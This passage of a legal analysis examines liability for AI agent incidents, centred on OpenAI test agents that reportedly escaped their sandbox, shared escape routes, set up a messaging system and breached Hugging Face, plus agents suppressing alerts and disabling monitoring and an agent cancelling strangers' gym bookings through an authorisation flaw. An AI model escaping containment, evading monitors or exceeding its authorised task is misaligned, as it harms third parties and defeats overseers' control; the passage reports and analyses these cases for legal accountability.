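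But the tests resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July (UTC) an agent was back on the internet. The agents had found other flaws in the same software, which OpenAI says nobody had known about. A company is not usually negligent for failing to fix a flaw it could not reasonably have found, but a plaintiff would describe the known weakness more broadly. By 5 July OpenAI knew that capable agents were looking for ways out, sharing what they learned and using a service that all of them could reach, and closing one route did not change that.

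Suppose that pausing for another two weeks to look for other routes would have cost $2 million, and that an intrusion would cost its victims $20 million. The pause would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an intrusion by more than ten percentage points. Because agents had already taken over an internal service once, a jury could easily believe that the pause would have reduced the chance by that much. OpenAI's lawyers would dispute both figures, and the $20 million figure depends on how much damage a reasonable company would have expected from a test it believed it had contained.

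OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the agents' messages in early July. This is a weak defence because employees' knowledge generally counts as the company's own, and an internal team had seen the messages in May and responders had seen them in June. If the warnings did not reach the people who could stop the tests, a plaintiff can argue that this was a separate failure. OpenAI's new procedures address this problem by setting out who must be told and who can stop a test, but the rule on later repairs would prevent a plaintiff from using them to prove negligence.

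### Would more care have prevented the intrusion?

The "but for" test applies separately to each alleged lapse. If OpenAI had kept the hacking tests closed after 5 July, the agents in those tests would not have attacked Hugging Face the following week. OpenAI could argue that it would have reopened the tests eventually, with the unknown flaws still there. A court would then have to decide whether a reasonable pause would have led to better isolation, as a plaintiff would argue, or only delayed the intrusion.

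The causal link is weaker for the decision on 27 June, because stopping that one run would not have closed the service to other agents. However, OpenAI reports that the research agents that set up a new messaging system on 8 July had been trained while the earlier messaging and internet access were available. They may have learned this behaviour then, in which case an earlier shutdown would have mattered more, but this would be hard to prove.

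The best evidence on monitoring comes from OpenAI's own report, which says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A plaintiff might be able to use this finding even though the new system is a later improvement, because courts often distinguish a company's investigation of an accident from the repairs that follow. But the alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June, when they looked at the activity and did not stop it.

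The other safeguards would probably also have helped. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's products cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1 percent of the earlier level. This is strong evidence that leaving them out contributed to the harm, but it does not prove negligence, because OpenAI wanted to know how the models would perform without them.

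To contest legal cause, OpenAI would describe the intrusion as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and unplanned communication between agents, and as the first known case of its kind. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable". The state's description is closer to the legal test, because the main danger of letting a hacking agent out of its sandbox is that it will hack someone. The test does not require OpenAI to have foreseen which company that would be. The unknown software flaws are also unlikely to count as a superseding cause, because the agents were meant to find such flaws.

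On this evidence, OpenAI probably acted reasonably in testing without the normal filters, but probably not in resuming on 7 July without better isolation or monitoring. Internal records could change that assessment. OpenAI's position would be much stronger if engineers had carefully checked the rebuilt service for other routes out before restarting, and far worse if someone had asked for a longer pause and a manager had said no in order to protect a launch date.

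### LASST v. OpenAI

No court has had to make that judgment in the two main lawsuits over the intrusion, because neither is an ordinary negligence claim for damages. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI's operating company and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a news report that quotes the complaint at length, LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute and uses the state's Unfair Competition Law to bring the alleged violation before a civil court.

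The computer-crime statute lets the owner of a hacked system sue for compensation, including the cost of finding out what the intruder changed. Hugging Face could sue under it, but LASST owns none of the systems. The Unfair Competition Law lets a wider group of plaintiffs sue over unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property themselves, but they cannot recover damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action.

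LASST therefore has to prove its own loss first. It says its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can lose money or property in this way, if it spends the time responding to a threat to its mission rather than preparing to sue. OpenAI will probably argue that briefing people about AI incidents is what LASST exists to do.

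LASST must also show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused someone or something else to do so. This standard is more demanding than negligence. According to Law360, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. The events of 27 June and 5 July support part of that allegation, but on those dates staff found misuse of OpenAI's own service. OpenAI says it did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

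The complaint tries to use AB 316 to meet the computer-crime statute's knowledge requirement. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it does not establish that OpenAI had the required knowledge. It also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI may argue that the section has little relevance to a plaintiff whose only loss is staff time.

The agents' own reasoning does not solve this problem either, because what an agent writes does not establish what anyone at OpenAI knew. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit research group, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. The complaint cites METR's findings that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" and that agents did not try to notify humans. The written reasoning would be more useful in a negligence case, as evidence that a monitor reading it could have found signs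 of misconduct.

LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents, and to make OpenAI pay LASST's lawyers' fees. Judges are often reluctant to grant orders that simply tell a defendant to obey the law. An order requiring particular kinds of isolation and monitoring would be more useful, but a judge would need expert help to write one.

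OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, and intrusions into Australian government websites. LASST uses these incidents to argue that the agents will probably escape again. The May attack came before the Hugging Face intrusion but became public only afterwards. In a negligence case, it would be evidence of notice only if someone at OpenAI knew of it by July.

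### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's suit in the same court on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's news summary *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, but it does not have to prove that it lost anything. Much of the complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring, while it broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. To win on this ground, the state would have to identify the statements and show that they were likely to mislead people. Careful testing would be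 a good defense to a negligence claim, but it would not excuse a false statement about how the company tests.

The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted every misleading communication to the public, the total could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

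OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The significance of this difference is unclear because "loss of control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an attack on another company. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents, so the state may not know how serious most of them were.

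Public nuisance is a claim against conduct that interferes with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. California has to show that the interference affects a considerable number of people and is substantial and unreasonable. It alleges in its complaint that any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet could be at risk. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove the dangers of lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was harmful.

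That case helps the state on the question of knowledge, but the lead paint was still on people's walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The state must therefore persuade the court that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger. OpenAI can point out that it shut down the research model in July and began rebuilding its test environment. But the state notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone.

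The state is seeking penalties, changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and the return of any money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly. None of these remedies would directly compensate Hugging Face for its investigation. But an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests could prevent more harm than a damages award, since the cost of one company's clean-up may be small for a developer of OpenAI's size.

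OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The complaint disputes the cooperation, alleging that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The court can test that allegation fairly early by reviewing what OpenAI handed over. The other disputed points will take longer to resolve, and neither suit has reached trial yet.

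### Other developers and the demands for records

OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out is partly an argument about industry custom. Other developers have had trouble with tests too. Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to police during testing, which also affected people outside the company. A negligence claim over that incident would raise similar questions about why a test had a working connection to the outside world and what staff had already seen. But a false tip and a multi-day break-in are different kinds of harm, so one is weak evidence of how foreseeable the other was. Under the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, a company that leaves out a practical precaution is also not excused because others have the same problem.

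On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, seeking to halt advanced AI development. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds credible evidence in their case that AI systems have got around safety controls, but considers their claims about threats to human survival speculative. A halt is a far larger remedy than the isolation and monitoring that might have protected Hugging Face. A court could accept that a developer tested carelessly and still refuse to stop it from developing models.

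State attorneys general are seeking information as well as suing. Pennsylvania belongs to the coalition that demanded transparency from OpenAI after the intrusion, and Bonta's office served its own subpoena on 30 September. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court in September to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI in July to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence. He requested those resources to help with future attacks, so the $100 million is not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses from the intrusion.

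The most valuable records for a negligence claim would be the messages between staff on 27 June and the discussion before the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's public report gives the outcome of both decisions but little of the reasoning. It does not name whoever approved the restart or describe the checks they asked for.

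## How is responsibility divided among developer, deployer and user?

OpenAI built the models that broke into Hugging Face and designed and ran the test environment, so it has few others to blame. Most claims over agents will have more defendants. For example, when an agent deleted PocketOS's data, four companies each controlled a safeguard that might have saved the data.

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns a percentage of fault only to parties whose carelessness helped cause the harm, so a company that took reasonable care is assigned none, even if it built the agent.

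The victim can also bear a share of the responsibility, as the barge owner did in *Carroll Towing*. Suppose the furniture maker sues over its $80,000 loss, and the jury finds it 60 percent responsible because it had switched off an approval step. It would still collect the other 40 percent, or $32,000, in California, but nothing in Texas, which, like many states, bars a claimant who bears more than half of the responsibility. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, bar almost any careless claimant.

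### Paying a share or paying the whole sum

Suppose a property company uses an agent to manage a building's water system. The agent raises the pressure to test a pipe, the pipe bursts, and the flood destroys $10 million of equipment in the laboratory next door. A jury assigns 20 percent of the responsibility to the model developer, 50 percent to the agent developer and 30 percent to the property company as deployer.

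Under several liability, each defendant owes the laboratory only its own share. Under joint and several liability, each owes the whole $10 million, though the laboratory cannot collect more than that in total. A defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution. The choice of rule matters mainly when a defendant is insolvent.

| Rule and situation | Model developer (20%) | Agent developer (50%) | Deployer (30%) | Laboratory receives |
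|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, all can pay | $2 million | $5 million | $3 million | $10 million |
| Several liability, agent developer insolvent | $2 million | $0 | $3 million | $5 million |
| Joint and several liability, all can pay | $2 million | $5 million | $3 million | $10 million |
| Joint and several liability, agent developer insolvent | $4 million | $0 | $6 million | $10 million |

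The last row assumes that the court divides the missing $5 million between the two solvent companies in proportion to their shares, 20 to 30. Without a rule for dividing the shortfall, the company that the laboratory chose to collect from can bear all of it. If the laboratory collected from the model developer, the developer would recover $3 million from the property company and pay the remaining $7 million, even though its share of responsibility is 20 percent.

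States divide liability differently. Florida mostly uses several liability. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as destroyed equipment, but not for pain and suffering. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the full damages only if its share of the fault is above 50 percent. The laboratory would therefore receive $10 million in California and $5 million in Florida or Texas.

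Joint and several liability makes a careless company pay for another party's carelessness. The argument for it is that somebody has to bear the missing $5 million, and the laboratory did nothing wrong. The rule matters a great deal for agents because many agent developers are small companies that build on models from a few large ones. A plaintiff in California has a good reason to sue the model developer even if its share of responsibility is likely to be small. Model developers might respond by requiring their customers to carry insurance, which would help victims but could shut out some small firms.

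### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest example of a jury dividing fault in a case about an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

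Autopilot is not an AI agent, since the driver had to watch the road the whole time, and the claims that went to trial were for a defective design and a failure to warn. But Florida divides fault in product cases much as it does in negligence cases. In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides's family at $59 million, so Tesla's part was

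0.33 × ($70 million + $59 million) ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so McGee's share of fault did not reduce them. Under several liability, Tesla did not owe McGee's part of the compensation, about $86 million. The plaintiffs had already settled with him for an undisclosed sum.

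Juries do not explain the percentages of fault they assign, but a law professor infers in Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) that the jurors accepted two main criticisms of the design. These were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for, and that the company did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention.

The pre-trial record strongly supports both. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the steering feature was, under the manual, only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee turn it on along a two-lane county road. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which switched Autopilot off because he was not paying attention. He often pulled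 over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued driving. Tesla's records showed this misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but did not sound an alarm or brake.

The plaintiffs also relied on Tesla's publicity. A company video had described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, though he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

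Tesla had good evidence against McGee as well. He admitted he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs, and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45-mile-an-hour limit. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that he was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. It also complained that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other accidents and missing crash data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

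For makers of agents, the 23 strikeouts are probably the most important evidence in the case. Tesla could see that a particular customer kept defeating its main safeguard, and one of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. A developer whose logs record a customer approving every request within a second has similar knowledge and could easily slow that customer down.

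The verdict may still be overturned. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

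Part of the appeal concerns how comparative fault affects punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times the compensation. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensation, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the punitive award. Tesla argues that it should be based on the $42.6 million left after subtracting McGee's share. That would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and reduce the total award to about $170 million.

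Business groups object to the finding of liability itself. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by three other trade associations, argues that the plaintiffs faulted Tesla for leaving out three features that were not industry custom in 2019: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera watching the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It warns that companies will abandon safety technology if offering some of it obliges them to offer more. By the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, industry custom would not excuse Tesla in an ordinary negligence case. The Chamber's argument may be stronger here because Florida's product statute requires a design to be judged by the technical knowledge of its time.

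It also mattered that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla, his 67 percent share of the fault would have barred him from recovering anything in most states. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* (2025) describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash. The driver had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on Tesla.

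### What should raise or lower a party's share?

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) calls for courts to divide responsibility by considering how risky each party's conduct was, including how aware the party was of the risk, and how strongly that conduct contributed to the harm.

| Factor | Raises a party's share | Lowers a party's share |
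|---|---|---|
| Control over the failed safeguard | Only this party could have set or changed it | Somebody else switched it off |
| Knowledge | The party had seen this kind of failure before | The party had no reasonable way to learn of it |
| Cost of prevention | A cheap step would have stopped the harm | Only giving up the agent would have stopped it |
| Profit | The party saved or earned money by leaving the safeguard out | The party gained nothing from the risk |
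| Warnings | The party ignored a specific warning | The party gave a clear warning that others could act on |

Control and the cost of prevention should usually count most in dividing responsibility, because they show who could most easily have stopped the harm. Profit should count least, because a profitable company is not more careless than a poor one. High earnings matter mainly when they explain why a company omitted a precaution. A warning should shift responsibility to its recipient only if the recipient could act on it.

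*Acting with AI* recommends that courts read the log of instructions and actions to find the point at which the agent went beyond the task its user had authorised. In one of its examples, from February 2026, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The user had reportedly let the agent find bugs, reply to people and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the article before it appeared. Because the user had authorised the agent to write posts, they would find it hard to avoid a substantial share of the responsibility. The developer's share would depend on whether it should have made the agent ask before publishing accusations about a named person.

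### The Australian booking case

ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported on 10 August 2026 that an AI agent had interfered with a gym's booking system. A man the broadcaster called Andrew had asked the agent to book his morning classes. He was using OpenClaw, a free program that people can run on their own computers. The model behind it was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*.

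The agent first told Andrew that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether it could move him to the top. According to the ABC's account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Genie in the Wild*, the agent replied that it had found "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people’s reservations", had tried this on the first person on the list, and had moved Andrew up to third. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, adds that Andrew had not explicitly approved removing anybody and that the agent could not reverse the removal.

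No court has examined this story. It depends on Andrew's account and the agent's messages, which may be wrong. Andrew has since deleted his blog post about it.

Nobody is likely to sue over a place on a gym's waiting list, but a customer might sue if the agent removed them from a port's waiting list for unloading slots and they lost a $100,000 cargo of fruit as a result.

The booking company would probably get the largest share of responsibility. Checking that customers can cancel only their own bookings is a basic, inexpensive precaution that only the company could have added. The company owed its other customers a reasonably secure system, even if it was the victim of a break-in. It could fairly raise the break-in against Andrew, and could make its own claim for the cost of cleaning up.

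Andrew's share of the responsibility would depend on what he understood. The agent had already told him it had bypassed one of the gym's rules, and he then asked for something he could get only at other customers' expense. But he asked only whether it was possible, and the agent acted before he could say no. A user who had simply asked for a class, without being told of a way around the rules, would deserve a much smaller share, perhaps none.

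OpenClaw's developers could have made the agent ask before it did something irreversible to a stranger. Their knowledge of the risk counts against them. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had said in February that the tool and its security were "simply not done yet", according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). This warning to users was honest but general, and the owner of the fruit would never have seen it. The developers' best argument is that they gave the program away and had no control over what Andrew connected it to.

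Anthropic trained the model that tried out a security flaw on a real customer. The company would have known far more than Andrew did about how often the model behaves this way, but nothing about the booking system. Its share of responsibility would depend on its test results and on whether better training could have prevented the action at a reasonable cost.

Australian states generally use proportionate liability, a form of several liability, for careless damage to property. If OpenClaw's developers could not pay their share, the owner of the fruit would bear that part of the loss.

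### Component suppliers and open-weight models

A model inside someone else's agent is in some ways like a component, such as a valve in a boiler. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the supplier of a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product and the combination caused the harm. If a sound model correctly follows instructions from a badly designed purchasing agent, the model developer has a good defence. The defence is weaker if the model failed to follow a clear instruction, or if the developer's engineers helped to design the agent's connection to the bank.

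Unlike a valve maker, most model developers keep control of their product after they sell it, because they run their models on their own servers. They can watch for dangerous use, change the model and cut off a customer, so their responsibility continues after the sale.

That control disappears with an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained numbers so that anyone can download, alter and run it. The developer cannot repair other people's copies or see how they use them. Axios notes that responsibility is even harder to divide when a business builds its agent on an open model in somebody else's cloud. A host that only rents out the servers should usually bear little responsibility, but one that sells the model as a finished service and chooses its settings has a more serious role.

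In the product liability case *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the safety guard from a meat grinder, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand and part of his arm. New York does not hold a manufacturer liable for defective design if its machine was safe when sold and a customer then removed the safety features. But the state's highest court held that the manufacturer could still have a duty to warn about the danger of using the grinder without its guard. The jury had assigned 5 percent of the two companies' responsibility to the manufacturer and 95 percent to the supermarket.

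A court could treat open-weight models similarly. If a company removes the training that makes a model refuse to break into computers, and its agent then breaks into one, that company should bear most of the loss. The original developer might still owe something if it knew how easily people could remove the safeguard and released the model without testing what would happen if they did. If the fault was already in the published model, a company's changes to some other part of it should not excuse the original developer. Experts can often check whether the fault was already there by running both versions on the same task.

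The European Union's new product liability directive favours victims more than most US law does. It treats a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as the manufacturer, and companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so calling a model open is not enough to exempt a company.

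### How indemnities move the cost

Penningtons Manches Cooper expects companies in an AI supply chain to keep dividing risk mainly through contract terms. One such term is an indemnity, a promise by one company to reimburse another for claims against it. An indemnity does not reduce what an outside victim can claim.

If the agent developer in the flood case had promised to cover any claim against the property company, the laboratory would still receive $10 million. The property company would pay its $3 million share and collect the same sum from the agent developer, whose total cost would rise from $5 million to $8 million. If the agent developer also had to indemnify the model developer in order to use its model, it would pay the full $10 million.

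If the agent developer is insolvent, its promises are worth little. The property company still owes the laboratory at least $3 million, and up to $6 million under joint and several liability if the court spreads the shortfall. A deployer that relies on an indemnity should therefore check that the other company has enough money or insurance to honour it. It should also check the wording, because many US courts will not make a company pay for another's carelessness unless the contract clearly says so. In 2023 several large AI companies promised to cover business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but such promises would not cover flood damage.

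An indemnity can also weaken the incentive to be careful. If the agent developer pays for all losses, the property company has less reason to limit the water pressure. A well-drafted indemnity would exclude losses caused by the deployer's own settings. A different type of term limits what a customer can recover for its own losses, and it can defeat a claim altogether.

### Should developers or deployers bear the most?

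Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Developers have the test results and can see failures across many customers. They can also fix a fault once for everyone, whereas each deployer would have to work around it separately. If a developer pays for the losses, it can include them in the agent's price, which will then reflect how dangerous the agent is.

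One argument for holding deployers responsible is that the developer sells a general product and does not know what it will control. The same agent can manage a hobbyist's calendar or a hospital's drug orders. The deployer chooses the task, grants the permissions and knows what harm a mistake would cause. Schneier's comparison with human staff supports this argument, since employers cannot usually pass their liability to the school that trained their employees. If developers always paid most of the damages, deployers would have little reason to withhold a password that gives broad access from an agent that did not need it.

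Tesla and the business groups supporting it would put most or all of the blame on a reckless user. This is reasonable when the user saw the danger and could have stopped it, as McGee could. It is much less reasonable for agents, because people buy them to avoid watching every step, and many harmful actions take only seconds. The clerk who asked the purchasing agent to pay the week's bills should bear little or no blame for a forged invoice the agent never showed anyone.

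The pattern of failures will often show whether the developer or the deployer should bear most of the loss. If an AI purchasing agent accepted forged bank details at forty customers with different settings, the fault was probably in the product, and the developer should bear most of the loss. If it failed only at one customer, which had raised the payment limit and turned off approvals, that customer should bear most of the loss as the deployer. Proving this requires records from other customers, which usually only the developer has. A court that suspects a common fault should therefore order the developer to produce those records before letting it blame a deployer's settings.

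## What can defeat a claim even when the company was careless?

Many claims over agents may fail before a jury divides the blame. Suppose the furniture maker can prove that the agent developer carelessly left out a check on new bank details. The developer can still defeat or reduce the claim by arguing that negligence law does not cover a loss of money alone, that the furniture maker agreed to a cap on damages, or that the check might not have stopped the payment.

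### The economic loss rule

Most harm from agents so far has been lost data, money or working time, so the first obstacle for claimants will usually be the economic loss rule. This rule often bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without personal injury or property damage. In 2025, for example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois agreed with Apple that the rule barred a consumer's claims.

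When the claimant has no contract with the company, the rule serves to limit liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's accounts, and a lender who relied on them lost its money. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because Judge Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indefinite time to an indeterminate class". The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2019, when local businesses sued over customers they lost after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. The court found no workable way to separate the businesses that should recover from those that should not. An agent that disabled a payment service for a day could create the same problem on a larger scale.

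For customers, the rule has a different purpose. It stops them from using a negligence claim to avoid contract terms they accepted when they could have bargained for protection. That reasoning is stronger for a bank that negotiates with its supplier for months than for a furniture maker that accepts standard terms by clicking "I agree".

Ramakrishnan shows how blunt the rule is with the example of a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and makes plausible remarks about the market, and a listener who buys shares on its advice loses money. The listener has no negligence claim against the trader. Present doctrine treats a developer whose model defrauds someone the same way, although most people would see a great difference between the two cases.

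One exception covers careless false statements on which the claimant relied. It may be the furniture maker's best chance if the developer claimed in its sales material that the agent confirms new bank details. Another exception covers special relationships. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let an outsider sue an investment bank over a fraud by one of its employees, because the bank allegedly knew or should have known of the risk from the employee's past behaviour. Ramakrishnan finds some support in this decision for the proposed duty over agents that act criminally. If courts agreed, claimants could use test results showing that a model deceives people, in place of an employee's past behaviour, to show that the company knew or should have known of the risk.

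### Does deleted data count as damaged property?

If an agent erased a claimant's data, the claimant can try to avoid the rule by arguing that the data is property. US courts disagree on whether this works.

Calvary Design Team, a technology business, lost access to all its stored data in a 2023 ransomware attack until it paid the attackers. It sued its consultant and its data storage and protection vendor in a Massachusetts court. Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026) reports that a judge let the negligence claims proceed in February 2026, holding that the complete loss of the data was "sufficiently tangible to qualify as property damage". The decision has limited weight because a trial court made it early in the case, and neither defendant disputed that data can be property.

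The New Hampshire Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in 2020 in *Mentis Sciences, Inc. v. Pittsburgh Networks, LLC*. According to Justia, an engineering firm permanently lost years of test data because its IT supplier had not backed it up properly. The firm faced "massively expensive" testing to recreate the data, but the court held that the economic loss rule barred its negligence claim.

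The timber yard is better placed than the engineering firm was, because it has no contract with the agent developer that a court could tell it to rely on. Its claim also depends heavily on what the agent did to the data. The Massachusetts judge distinguished earlier cases in which hackers had copied data that the owners still had. The yard can therefore use the judge's reasoning if the agent erased its orders, but probably not if the agent only copied its price list.

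Claimants should also look for physical damage, since even a small amount could be enough to bring a negligence claim, according to *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation*, a note by the law firm White and Williams.

### What have customers agreed to?

Customers of the main agent products have accepted terms that make them responsible for what the agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) tell users of its personal agents, called dots, "You are responsible for actions they take". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn that these may not "operate as you intended". Cursor's *Terms of Service* go further by requiring customers who let its coding agent run code without review to assume all the risks, including data loss, and to ensure "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring" themselves.

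A clause that makes the customer responsible may not excuse the developer's own carelessness, since many US courts require clear wording for that. Cursor's clause is more likely to defeat a claim because the customer expressly accepts the risk. The developer could still have trouble relying on that clause if it knew about the flaw that caused the loss and the customer did not.

Caps on damages are usually a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limits a consumer's recovery to the previous 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic and Cursor use the same formula with six months' fees. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and the agent buys a $3,000 holiday that nobody asked for, the subscriber could recover at most $240 under OpenAI's cap and $120 under the other two.

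Choosing a different provider is unlikely to help. Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer*, a survey of the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, found that all four shifted the risk to the user and that paying for a better plan made no material difference.

Businesses get larger caps on damages because they pay more. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit damages to 12 months' fees, even for negligence. If the purchasing agent's developer used the same formula and charged the furniture maker $500 a month, the furniture maker could recover at most $6,000 of its $80,000 loss.

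The same commercial terms exclude compensation for lost data, lost profits and "consequential" losses, meaning those that follow indirectly from a breach. In the New Hampshire case, the court treated the cost of recreating the data and the lost business as consequential, so a similar clause also defeated the contract claim. Calvary may have the same problem with its consultant, because their contract excluded consequential damages for loss of data.

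Terms also determine where a customer can sue. OpenAI's consumer terms require arbitration, a private process without a jury, unless the customer opts out within 30 days, though they allow individual claims in small claims court. They also ban class actions, so people with small losses cannot sue together. Cursor switched from arbitration to the courts of two Texas counties on 13 August, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Its terms now apply Texas law, which bars claimants from recovering damages if they were mostly to blame.

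English law gives customers more protection. A business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and terms that limit its liability for other losses must be reasonable or, in consumer contracts, fair.

These terms don't bind the timber yard, which never agreed to them, but an outsider's claim may still cost a customer money. Anthropic's consumer terms require a user to reimburse the company for outsiders' claims over that user's use of its services. Its commercial terms are narrower and require businesses to cover claims over their inputs or their misuse of the service, so an individual may have promised more than a large company did.

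### When does gross negligence defeat a cap?

In many states, a company cannot use a contract to avoid liability for gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a monitoring company received alarm signals from a fire in a Manhattan tower but did not call the fire department, apparently because its dispatcher thought the system was out of service. New York's highest court held that a jury could find gross negligence, which would defeat a clause excluding damages entirely or one limiting them to a nominal sum, as a $100 cap appears to do.

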